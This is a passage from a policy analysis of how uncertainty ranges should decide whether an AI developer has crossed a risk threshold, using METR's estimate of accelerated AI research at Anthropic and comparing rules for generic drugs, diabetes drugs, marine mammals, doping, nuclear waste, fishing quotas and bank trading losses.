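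Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure could be misleading. Only the first explanation would be a reason to doubt that Anthropic had reached the threshold.

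METR's overall judgement also drew on interviews and internal evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range has no stated confidence level, but it reflects METR's uncertainty better than the 95% interval does because it allows for more than errors in the scores. The range applies to tasks with clear goals and gradable results, and progress on more open-ended work may be slower.

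METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but it was substantially uncertain about that figure and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. In an informal poll, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In the simple model above, a true 12-fold speed-up would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, so the poll is consistent with the main estimate.

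News coverage often left out these ranges. The summary of an Associated Press story that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the company as developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". It did not mention that METR considered 1.3 a reasonable possibility.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms where a redaction mattered, but outsiders can't reproduce the step from the public benchmark result to the broader judgement of about two.

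Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Avoiding that acceleration is a better reason to redact than commercial secrecy alone, because if the danger is that AI progress becomes too fast to control, publishing ways to speed it up would add to the danger. But withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were needed for safety.

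Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. But other experts could have tried different interpretations. Without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

### The statements to investors

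Anthropic changed its position in the prospectus for its planned public share sale, filing versions on 26 October, 2 November and 10 November. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2 November version included new text on AI safety. Cotra quotes Anthropic's statement in that version that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the 10 November version, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

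Between those two filings, METR published its reports and Cotra argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Either publication may have influenced the declaration. Securities law may have influenced it too, because investors can sue over a prospectus that omits an important risk. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or around $60 billion in total. In an offering that large, omitting a likely crossing could cost far more than disclosing one too early.

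Because the declaration relied on expected progress, Anthropic didn't have to show that the measured rate had already passed a factor of two. This was a reasonable use of the clause, since the estimates had been rising and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the word "expect" was already in the policy in August, so a company just below two that expected its progress to keep accelerating would have met the threshold then as well. The public sentence about "not yet" reaching a factor of two described only the current pace, while the clause also covers expected progress.

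The declaration did not require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic's plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, "eyes on everything" monitoring of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, stronger internal attempts to break its safeguards, and externally reviewed Risk Reports. Its firmer promises to delay development depend on what competitors have. Anthropic had still not reworded the clause by 2 December.

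### The chance that the rate had doubled

METR's interval can be turned into a rough probability that the rate had doubled by October. This requires treating it as a distribution for the true rate, which a confidence interval is not, strictly speaking. Suppose that the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, that 1.9 is the median and that 2.8 is the 97.5th percentile. The standard deviation above the median, on a logarithmic scale, is then

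σ = ln(2.8/1.9)/1.96 ≈ 0.198,

and the chance that the true acceleration is greater than two is

1 − Φ(ln(2/1.9)/0.198) ≈ 1 − Φ(0.26) ≈ 40%.

This calculation uses a separate spread for each side because 1.9 isn't in the middle of the interval, even on a logarithmic scale. A single lognormal curve fitted to the two ends would have a median of about 2.05 and give a 56% chance of a doubling. The probability is therefore close to 50%, and can be above or below it depending on how an analyst interprets the same three published numbers.

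At 40%, the cost-ratio rule favours acting if a missed crossing is at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At 56%, it does so even if a missed crossing is slightly less bad. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, if also lognormal, gives about 48% whatever confidence level the range represents, and the required ratio is about 1.1. Someone who worries about AI that builds its own successors would probably accept any of these ratios, but a company that waits for its best estimate to reach two in effect rejects them.

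Doubts about the method could considerably lower the probability of a doubling. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to the 1.9 estimate and the 1.4 estimate from all developers' models, with the same relative uncertainty around each. The probability falls to about 22%, and acting makes sense only if a missed crossing is at least 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

The estimate depends just as much on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's clause also requires comparing it with the fastest extended rate from before AI contributed significantly. A relatively slow period before late 2025 may have made the acceleration look larger than it was. If the fastest rate over three generations was 15% above METR's baseline, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.65, the chance of a true doubling would be about 17%, and the required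 cost ratio would be about five.

Attribution to AI is less of an obstacle, because Anthropic's clause requires only that AI be plausibly responsible for a substantial part of a doubling. If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, AI alone raised the rate by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). A stricter clause that required AI alone to double the rate would need a total acceleration of 2.25, which has about a 20% chance on the same assumptions. This difference comes entirely from the wording, so more data wouldn't remove it.

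### What a range-based clause would have changed

A clause specifying how to treat uncertainty would have settled whether METR's October estimate crossed the threshold. The table compares four possible rules. Its last column assumes that the interval's relative width stays constant as the estimate changes.

| Rule for declaring a doubling | Verdict on METR's figures | Estimate needed to trigger it |
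|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 95% interval is at least 2 | Not crossed (1.5) | About 2.5 |
| Best estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed (1.9) | 2.0 |
| Chance of exceeding 2 is at least 10% | Crossed (about 40%) | About 1.55 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval is at least 2 | Crossed (2.8) | About 1.36 |

Either of the last two rules would almost certainly have triggered in August, when Anthropic's estimate was just below two. The company would then have declared the threshold met about three months earlier. Anthropic would also have found it harder to publish "not yet by a factor of 2" without the range, because the range would have decided the outcome. An earlier declaration might have prompted an external review while the July models were still the newest. Some of the planned work, such as the security projects, takes long enough that three months could matter.

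The upper-end rule has a serious drawback because it would trigger at an estimate of only 1.36, when the chance of a true doubling is 2.5%. It would trigger at an even lower estimate if the interval widened, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. A 10% rule seems better for starting external reviews and notifying a regulator, with a higher probability required before a company must delay a model.

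But the clause would also have to specify the index, the models to include, the baseline period and the assumption about task difficulty before anyone calculates the result. Otherwise, under any of the four rules, a company could decide whether the rule triggers by choosing an analysis after seeing the results. For example, with the 1.4 estimate and the same relative uncertainty, the upper end is about 2.1, so the upper-end rule still narrowly triggers. With the lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, the upper end is about 1.6, and the rule doesn't trigger.

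Setting all this in advance has drawbacks, as Anthropic found with its sixfold safety buffer. An index chosen in January could also be a poor guide by December if models reach the maximum score on its benchmarks. Anthropic's preference for a broad definition and a reasoned argument is a sensible response. Anthropic also gave METR unusually good access and openly acknowledged the doubt in its private report. The weakness in August was that the public got the conclusion without the doubt, and no rule determined how much doubt was too much.

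As a compromise, the policy could name a default method and let the company depart from it if the company publishes both results and explains why. For example, if Anthropic had used an all-developer index to report 1.4, it would also have had to publish the 1.9 from the default method. Outsiders could then see how much the conclusion depended on the choice of method.

Outsiders could not enforce the threshold without the redacted evidence, and no wording of the clause would have made that evidence public. METR saw much of it, but only by agreement, and Anthropic could decline its requests. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A regulator that could inspect the records confidentially would be a more routine way to obtain the evidence, and would answer Anthropic's concern about helping other developers go faster.

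## Regulators that test one end of an uncertainty range against a limit

Regulators of drugs, wildlife and sport have written rules that set out in advance how uncertainty affects the verdict, which Anthropic's clause on doubling lacks. US rules on generic drugs, diabetes drugs and marine mammals resolve uncertainty against the industry, while anti-doping rules resolve it in the athlete's favour. These rules work because the regulator fixes the method and the confidence level, and other people can repeat the measurement. A few AI capability tests come close to these conditions, but AI models change much faster than drugs.

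### Generic drugs

To sell a generic drug in the United States, a manufacturer generally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its copy is bioequivalent to the original, which means the body absorbs both at about the same rate and to about the same extent. In the usual trial, healthy volunteers take the copy and the original on separate occasions, in random order. Researchers then compare the drug's peak concentration in the blood and the total exposure over time.

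FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) says that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of a generic drug's average to the original's should lie within 80.00% to 125.00%. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a manufacturer that uses another method has to justify it. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft that the agency finalised in May 2026, explains that the interval combines two one-sided tests, one that the ratio is above 80% and one that it is below 125%. Each test has a 5% error rate, so a generic drug whose true ratio is exactly 80% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

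For a standard trial with n volunteers, the ends of the interval are the measured ratio divided by, and multiplied by,

exp(t × s × √(2/n)),

where s is how much one person's absorption varies between occasions, on a logarithmic scale, and t is a multiplier that falls from 1.81 with 12 volunteers towards 1.64 with very many. The table assumes that absorption varies by 25% within a person and compares a copy that averages 95% of the original with one that averages 88%.

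| Volunteers | Copy averaging 95% | Copy averaging 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 79.2 to 114.0%, fails | 73.3 to 105.6%, fails |
| 24 | 84.1 to 107.3%, passes | 77.9 to 99.4%, fails |
| 48 | 87.3 to 103.4%, passes | 80.9 to 95.7%, passes |

The first copy has a good average but fails with 12 volunteers because the trial is too small to rule out a ratio just below 80%. If its true ratio is 95%, a trial of that size has about a 30% chance of success, while one with 28 volunteers has about an 80% chance. The 2022 draft made the manufacturer responsible for enrolling enough people, recommended at least an 80% chance of success, and set a minimum of 12 usable participants.

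The second copy passes with 48 volunteers even though its interval excludes 100%. The trial shows that the copy delivers less of the drug than the original, but that the shortfall is within the limit. Under US law, a copy is bioequivalent if its absorption does "not show a significant difference" from the original's. If the FDA had read this as an ordinary test for a difference, the second copy would have passed with 12 volunteers, when its interval still included 100%, and failed with 24 or 48. Manufacturers would then have had a reason to run the smallest trials they could. The novice biology trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is far too wide to fit between 0.8 and 1.25, so by the FDA's standard the trial does not show that AI makes no difference.

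A strict interval rule would achieve little if manufacturers could repeat a study until it passed. A copy with a 5% chance of wrongly passing one study has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The FDA therefore requires applicants to submit every study of the same formulation, including pilot studies and failures. Applicants can drop a volunteer's results only if records made at the time show a breach of the trial's protocol, not just because a statistical test flags the results as outliers.

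*Common Bioequivalence Study Design Deficiencies and How to Avoid Them* (Zhang, 2026) describes manufacturers that responded to a failed study by recruiting more volunteers, or adding variables to the statistical model, until it passed. The FDA rejected both practices. Zhang, who works at the agency, also lists having too few volunteers among the most common causes of failed studies, so manufacturers do bear the burden of doubt in practice. A manufacturer that is very unsure how many volunteers it needs can use an adaptive design, which lets it recruit more under rules fixed before the study starts.

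The rule is cheap to apply because blood concentration is a good proxy for a drug's effects. The copy contains the same active ingredient as the original, so if it reaches the blood in the same way, it should have much the same effects. A study of a few dozen healthy people can therefore replace trials in thousands of patients. An interval rule becomes expensive when regulators don't trust the proxy and measure the harm itself, as the FDA did with diabetes drugs.

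### Diabetes drugs

Before 2008, the FDA approved drugs for type 2 diabetes if they lowered blood sugar and looked safe in trials that typically lasted six months. In 2007, a pooled analysis of 43 fairly small trials linked one approved drug, rosiglitazone, to 43% more heart attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98% more. Critics accused the FDA of failing to protect the public, and its advisers voted 14 to 2 for requiring evidence on heart risk for every new type 2 diabetes drug.

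FDA's guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two limits on the ratio between the rate of events such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among people taking a new drug and the rate in a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's 95% interval had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, no further trial was usually necessary. Uncertainty counted against the company at both stages, but a drug that met the first limit could reach patients while the company gathered the rest of the evidence.

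The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of events. With two groups of equal size and d events in total, the upper end is approximately

measured ratio × exp(1.96 × 2/√d).

A trial needs about 122 events to give a drug with no effect on the heart a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit, and about 611, or about five times as many, for the 1.3 limit. If 2% of participants have an event each year, recording 611 events means following roughly 10,000 people for three years.

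The FDA also warned that a measured risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8. An interval centred on 1.5 and ending at 1.8 starts at 1.25, which would be strong evidence that the drug raises the risk by at least a quarter. A trial with about 460 events and that measured ratio could just meet the 1.8 limit. Testing the upper end helps protect patients from drugs whose risks are poorly measured, but if the limit is loose, a drug that a large trial shows to be harmful can still pass. The FDA therefore told companies to consider the point estimate and the whole interval as well, though it didn't define a reassuring estimate.

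The FDA expected companies to meet the limits mostly by pooling their existing trials. *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016) found that every new type of diabetes drug approved since 2008 had instead gone through a dedicated heart trial, typically with 5,000 to 15,000 people. The first six trials to report enrolled almost 50,000 people in total, and all six drugs passed. *Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials in Type 2 Diabetes* (2018) counted nine trials that had reported by 2018, 13 that were under way and four that had ended early.

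Cost figures are incomplete. diaTribe's *A Complicated Case of the Heart* reports that a patient who spoke to an FDA panel put the combined cost of two of the trials at $300 million. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reports that an executive at the drug company Eli Lilly said the guidance might double the cost of a development programme. Companies had an interest in stressing the expense, but trials of this size are clearly expensive.

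The interval rule also led companies to recruit people at high risk of heart disease, because events accumulate faster among them, which narrows the interval sooner. Regier and colleagues interviewed ten experts, several of whom objected that the results might not apply to ordinary patients. When companies used early results for approval, disclosing them could disrupt the rest of the trial. Sanofi withdrew an application in 2013 to avoid that risk.

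The most valuable findings were ones the rule didn't require. Empagliflozin reduced the main heart risk by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%, and liraglutide reduced the main risk by 13%. Other trials found more heart failure with saxagliptin and more amputations with canagliflozin, according to AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018). One expert had called it an enormous waste to run such trials on drugs that nobody suspected of harm, but he softened his view after the empagliflozin results and conceded that the trial might not have happened without the guidance.

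In October 2018, the FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk, even without any warning sign. They voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement. They also wanted data on other kinds of harm, and follow-up requirements based on each drug's own warning signs. The agency nevertheless withdrew the guidance containing the requirement in March 2020. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the draft that replaced it, explains that none of the trials found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events, and some found a benefit. In its announcement, FDA (2020) said the draft no longer recommended that every drug "uniformly rule out a specific degree of risk".

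The draft instead sets a minimum amount of evidence, including at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, 1,500 patients who take it for at least a year and 500 who take it for at least two. It also sets minimum numbers of older patients and of people with heart or kidney disease. If 1% of patients have a heart event each year and the control group is equally large, the uncertainty range for a harmless drug would have an upper end of about 1.55. The minimum evidence could therefore still satisfy the old limit for approval, but usually not the stricter one that followed.

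The FDA's reasoning is sensible, because such an expensive test is hard to justify if every drug passes. But those passes don't prove that the rule was unnecessary. The eight that the FDA cited to its advisers in 2018 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 37%. Critics had also feared that companies would abandon drugs at the first sign of heart trouble. If some did, the rule may have kept dangerous drugs off the market that were never recorded as failures.

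The rosiglitazone case supports the FDA's decision more directly. The original alarm about the drug's heart risk was based on an interval whose lower end was only just above no effect. After further evidence, the agency concluded that the risk was much less worrying than it had seemed and lifted its restrictions.

### Deaths of marine mammals

The US Marine Mammal Protection Act limits how many whales, dolphins and seals people may kill, mostly by accident in fishing gear. The limit, called the potential biological removal, is

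cap = N_min × ½R_max × F.

R_max is the fastest rate at which the population can grow in a year. F is a recovery factor of up to 1, which is lower for populations in a worse state. N_min is the minimum population estimate, a figure that the true population is reasonably sure to exceed. In practice, the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) uses the 20th percentile of the survey estimate. If the uncertainty is lognormal, this is

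N_min = N / exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²)),

where N is the best estimate and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the survey's standard error divided by N.

If a survey finds 10,000 animals, and the growth rate is 0.04 and the recovery factor is 0.5, using the best estimate would give a cap of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 100 deaths a year, however imprecise the survey was. With a CV of 0.8, the minimum estimate is about 5,530 animals and the cap is about 55. With a CV of 0.2, the minimum is about 8,460 and the cap is about 85. More precise surveys therefore give a higher cap, although the gain shrinks as precision improves. Halving the CV from 0.8 to 0.4 adds about 17 deaths to the cap, and halving it again adds about 12.

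This formula has no pass mark, so a slightly worse survey lowers a fishery's cap by only a few deaths. A manufacturer whose interval ends at 79.9%, by contrast, gets no approval. A regulator could treat AI models similarly by letting a developer offer a new model to more users as the evidence about it improves.

The incentive to measure well is weaker than it looks from the formula, because the government does most of the surveys while fishing fleets benefit from the higher cap. A fleet can press for more surveys or help pay for them, but its competitors share the gain. In drug approval, the company that pays for a larger trial gets the whole benefit.

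The percentile also covers only random error in the survey. In guidelines revised after a review, NMFS (2023) included two weaknesses in the minimum estimate among the topics to address: the years after a survey and sources of bias. A survey from several years ago may have a narrow interval around a number that is no longer correct, and a method that counts some animals twice will give too high a figure however often the agency repeats it. The agency can't rely on a low percentile to make up for such errors, so it has to correct for them separately.

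If deaths exceed the cap, NMFS classifies the population as "strategic", which can lead to a plan to reduce deaths but doesn't automatically close a fishery. The number of deaths is usually an estimate too, based on a sample of fishing trips. If the estimate is 60 deaths and the cap is 55, the true number may still be below the cap. The rule therefore uses a cautious estimate of population size, but not necessarily of deaths.

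### Anti-doping tests and food limits

Anti-doping authorities treat measurement uncertainty differently depending on the substance. For most banned drugs, any amount in an athlete's sample is a violation, according to French Business Law's *Article R232-43 of the French Sports Code*. The laboratory must identify the drug, but its uncertainty about the quantity doesn't matter. For a few substances that athletes may take in limited amounts, or that can appear in small amounts for innocent reasons, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets a threshold and a higher decision limit. The laboratory reports a violation only if its reading exceeds the decision limit.

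WADA's threshold for the asthma drug salbutamol is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine. If the largest standard uncertainty allowed is 10%, a one-sided 95% guard band adds 164.5 (1.645 × 100), for a total of 1,164.5. WADA rounds decision limits up to two significant figures, as Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* notes, so the limit becomes 1,200. An athlete whose true level is exactly 1,000 then has about a 2% chance of a reading above the limit. One whose true level is 1,100, which is over the threshold, has about an 82% chance of a reading that doesn't exceed the limit.

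The rule gives athletes the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation can end a career. Such a rule would normally help violators more when measurements are less precise, as the less precise police radar helped speeding drivers. Anti-doping authorities prevent that by basing the decision limit on the largest uncertainty they allow, not on each laboratory's own. If a laboratory with 20% uncertainty could calculate its own limit, the same formula would give 1,400. Under the common limit, it would have to improve its method before it could report results. *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012) describes these decision rules as part of a wider set of standards for accredited laboratories. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) lists nine amendments to the standards between 2003 and 2021, and the latest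 revision applies from January 2027.

Inspectors who enforce EU limits on contaminants in food also give the benefit of the doubt to the business they are inspecting. They reject a batch only if it exceeds the limit beyond reasonable doubt after they allow for measurement uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 10 micrograms per kilogram, the reading is 11.5 and the uncertainty is 2. The batch passes because 11.5 − 2 = 9.5, which is below 10. The consumer bears the risk, which is easier to defend if the limit is well below the level at which the contaminant does harm.

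### What the rules have in common

The next table shows the burden of doubt under each rule. The last column applies the cost-ratio rule, treating confidence levels as if they were probabilities.

| Subject | What the evidence must show | Who loses if it is unclear | Implied cost of the two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drugs | Both ends of a 90% interval within 80% to 125% | Manufacturer | Wrong approval 19 times as bad as wrong rejection |
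| Diabetes drugs, 2008 to 2020 | Upper end of a 95% interval below 1.8, then 1.3 | Manufacturer | Wrong approval 39 times as bad as wrong rejection |
| Marine mammals | Deaths below a cap based on the 20th percentile | Fishing industry | Overestimating the population 4 times as bad as underestimating it |
| Doping thresholds | Reading above the threshold by 1.645 standard errors | Anti-doping authority | Wrongful finding 19 times as bad as a missed violation |

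The ratios don't show how strict a rule is overall, because a regulator can offset a demanding confidence level with a generous limit. The diabetes rule has the highest ratio in the table, but its first limit would let a company sell a drug while a 70% increase in heart risk was still possible. People who debate a rule therefore have to look at both the confidence level and the limit.

All four rules specify how to get from raw data to a verdict. The FDA tells manufacturers how to calculate the interval and what they may leave out, and NMFS has a formula for the minimum population. Each rule also sets a confidence level that neither side can change after seeing the data. Other people can repeat the measurement or at least check it. For example, a second laboratory can test a urine sample, and the FDA can reanalyse a company's trial data.

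Prescribing a method also reduces errors that an interval doesn't cover. A fast-acting drug can reach its peak concentration within minutes, so a trial that takes its first blood sample after half an hour may miss the peak. Zhang lists this as a common deficiency. More volunteers wouldn't help, because every reading would come too late. The FDA therefore recommends a first sample 5 to 15 minutes after the dose, followed by two to five more within the hour. Weak elicitation in AI testing is a similar problem. A regulator could specify a minimum token budget, a set of tools and a number of hours of expert effort. This would not guarantee that testers find everything a model can do, but it would stop a developer from passing because it put little effort into elicitation.

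### AI evaluations under the same conditions

The table checks five AI measurements from earlier sections for a prescribed method, a fixed confidence level and repeatability.

| Measurement | Prescribed method | Fixed confidence level | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | Mostly, but not the number of runs | 95% | Yes, with access to the model |
| METR's time horizons | Published, but the tasks change | 95% | Yes, while hard enough tasks remain |
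| Novice biology trial | Main measure fixed in advance | 95% | In principle, at high cost |
| EU training compute | Any method accurate to within 30% | None | Yes, from the developer's records |
| Doubled pace of AI research | None | None | Only with the company's internal data |

The simulated network attack comes closest to matching the FDA's rules, but the standard that Anterola and colleagues propose would still need a set number of runs, a requirement to report every run, including those from abandoned attempts, and a rule for excluding runs that go wrong. The FDA's approach to outliers would suit AI tests well. A developer could drop a run only if the log showed a specific fault, such as a server crash, and the protocol had listed that fault in advance.

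The trigger in that standard, a first completion, is also more like the rule for drugs banned in any amount than like a doping threshold. For those drugs, an anti-doping laboratory only checks that the substance is present, and the athlete can have a second sample analysed. An independent reviewer could similarly confirm a model's completion.

The biology trial has the same design as a drug trial and could in principle support a similar rule. The rule might require a developer to show that the upper end of the 95% interval for uplift was below 2, which would rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded without it, a trial would need roughly 900 participants to have an 80% chance of passing. That is about six times as many as took part in 2025, but far fewer than in any of the diabetes trials. A large AI company could afford such a trial,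 but a bigger problem is that passing would provide little evidence about the next model.

The two-stage diabetes rule would be difficult to copy for AI. A drug's molecule stays the same, so a diabetes drug's five-year record still describes the pill that patients take a decade later. But an AI developer may replace its model within months, and users can find better ways to prompt the old one in the meantime. By the time a developer had met the stricter limit, it might no longer offer the model, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could have modified it. An interval rule for AI therefore suits tests that take days better than trials that take months.

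METR's time horizons are quick enough to measure, but their scale isn't stable. By contrast, the ratio of a copy to the original drug means the same thing in every trial and has no upper limit. When METR adds harder tasks, it improves the measurement but changes what a given number of hours represents. A regulator could handle this by requiring testers to run several older models on every new version of the task set. If those models' scores stayed about the same, the regulator could leave the threshold unchanged.

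Anthropic's clause on the pace of AI research meets none of the conditions. It doesn't specify the index, the baseline or the choice of models, so the company could change them after seeing the results, the kind of change the FDA rejects in drug trials. Adding a confidence level would help little until the company had settled the method.

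## Regulators that set limits as probabilities, and how these are enforced

Regulators can enforce a limit stated as a probability if the event happens often enough to count, or if they can check the calculation behind the probability. For example, bank supervisors count days with large trading losses, and the regulator of a nuclear waste site checks a simulation. Some AI events, such as safeguard failures, also happen often enough to count. Catastrophes do not, and experts have not agreed on a method for calculating their probability that a regulator could prescribe.

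### Nuclear waste

A nuclear waste repository has to hold its contents for thousands of years, so nobody can wait to see whether it works. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Containment requirements* (2006) limits how much radioactive material may escape in the 10,000 years after disposal. The chance of exceeding a listed quantity must be less than 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that quantity must be less than 1 in 1,000. The rule states that proof "in the ordinary sense" is impossible, so it requires a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, judged on the record before the agency.

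A companion rule, EPA's *Results of performance assessments* (2006), prescribes the statistical method. The operator assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as how easily fluid passes through an old borehole plug. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates a curve showing the chance that releases exceed each level, and repeats this with new values. The operator must show with 95% confidence that the average of the curves meets both limits.

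The rule also requires enough curves to give at least a 95% probability that the highest is in the top 1% of all those the model could produce. If the curves are drawn independently, the chance that at least one of n curves is in the top 1% is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at n = 299.

Specifying the average stops the operator from choosing a more favorable summary after seeing the results. But the average can meet the limit even when some curves far exceed it. Suppose 270 of 300 curves give a 1% chance of exceeding the lower limit, and the other 30 give a 60% chance. The average is 6.9%, so the site passes, even though one in ten plausible sets of inputs gives six times the permitted 10%. The site would fail a rule based on the 95th percentile. The 95% confidence requirement doesn't solve this problem because it covers only the randomness of the draws, and more draws would make the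 average more precise without adding any information about the site.

EPA applied these rules to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the US Department of Energy (DOE) buries waste from nuclear weapons work in a layer of salt about 650 metres underground. DOE applied for certification in 1996 and calculated 300 curves. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (1998) describes how the agency checked the model behind them, which had almost 1,600 inputs. EPA examined 465 inputs in detail, had concerns about 58, and found that 27 of those significantly affected the results. It then made DOE repeat the whole assessment with revised values that EPA chose. Average releases roughly tripled but were still less than a tenth of the limits.

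The wide margin made other disagreements easier to settle. A review panel found DOE's model of how gas pressure pushes solid waste up a borehole inadequate, but EPA accepted the results after a more realistic model predicted smaller releases. If the total had been just below the limit, critics would have had good reason to dispute every input.

Human behaviour was the hardest input to estimate. EPA expects no releases unless somebody drills into the site, according to its *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (2022), the fourth renewal of the certification. The probability of a release therefore depends on what drillers will do over 10,000 years, which nobody can forecast. EPA's rules require DOE to assume that future drillers will use the methods used in the surrounding basin at the time of the application. In 1998, one critic wanted the model to assume that 30% of wells would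 be drilled with air instead of mud, which might bring up more waste. EPA found that at most 1.65% of wells in the basin had used air, and left the method out. It also calculated that including air drilling would not have changed the decision.

EPA wrote the drilling rule to prevent "endless speculation", and the rule makes the calculation possible to check. But the resulting probability depends on prescribed assumptions and may differ greatly from the actual chance of a release.

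DOE has to apply for recertification every five years, and EPA can modify, suspend or revoke the certification. An accident in 2014 contaminated part of the repository and stopped disposal for nearly three years. The accident changed the design that DOE had to model, but it provides little evidence about compliance with the 10,000-year limits, which apply after disposal. Calculated releases in the 2019 application were higher than in the previous one, partly because of cautious assumptions about the areas DOE had abandoned. EPA told DOE to assume a more soluble form of plutonium in future unless it could justify another approach.

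The design is still changing. EPA's *Approval of Replacement Waste Panels 11 and 12* (2025) allowed DOE to replace lost disposal space after a new assessment. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in August 2026 DOE decided to excavate seven more panels and moved the expected closure date to about 2083. A probability that EPA accepted in 1998 would be a poor guide to the risk from this larger site, so the duty to recalculate matters as much as the original limit.

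### A fishing quota with an 18% chance of success

In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Daley* (Edwards, 2000), a US federal appeals court enforced a probability that the law does not state. NMFS, the agency that caps marine mammal deaths, also sets a yearly quota for summer flounder. Its regulations required the quota to "assure" that fishing deaths stayed within a target rate. The table shows the three quotas considered for 1999, as described in the opinion.

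| Quota | Who proposed it | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| 14.645 million pounds | The regional council's monitoring committee | 50% |
| 18.52 million pounds | NMFS, which adopted it | At most 18% |
| 20.20 million pounds | The regional council | 3% |

Environmental groups sued, and the trial court deferred to NMFS because the law did not say how certain a quota had to be. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that nobody could have much confidence in a measure "at least four times as likely to fail as to succeed". It held that the quota needed at least a 50% chance of meeting the target.

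The breach was easy to prove because both sides accepted the agency's own estimate that the quota had an 18% chance of success. The judges did not need to model the flounder population or wait for the season's results. Those results would have proved little, since a quota with an 18% chance of success will sometimes succeed, and even one with a 50% chance fails half the time.

The figure also made it harder for NMFS to defend the quota with vague assurances. The agency argued that larger-mesh nets and a voluntary allowance for flounder caught by accident would improve the odds, but it had not estimated by how much. Edwards also noted that the 18% already included the effect of part of that allowance, so NMFS was counting some of the benefit twice. If the agency had written only that its quota gave "reasonable assurance", the challengers would probably have needed their own population model,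 and the court might have deferred to the agency's scientists.

A 50% standard is not very protective. Under the cost-ratio rule, it implies that overfishing and an unnecessarily low quota are equally bad, although the government had conceded that conservation comes first. The court called 50% the least that the law required, but regulators can easily end up aiming for the minimum. *United Boatmen v. Gutierrez*, a later case, describes a strategy for 2006 that set the quota at 23.59 million pounds, the level with at least a 50% chance of success. The regional council recommended a higher quota of 26 million pounds.

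The case also shows why an organisation might prefer not to calculate a probability, since NMFS lost largely because of a number it had published itself. An AI company with no duty to publish a probability could avoid this problem by describing its risk as "low". To enforce probability limits in this way, a regulator would have to require companies to calculate and disclose their risk as a probability.

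### Bad trading days at banks

Banks' daily losses provide a more direct test, because the predicted event happens several times a year. A bank estimates its value-at-risk, a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the estimates are accurate, the bank should have about 2.5 "exceptions", or days with a larger loss, in 250 trading days (about a year). Backtesting compares these estimates with the bank's actual results.

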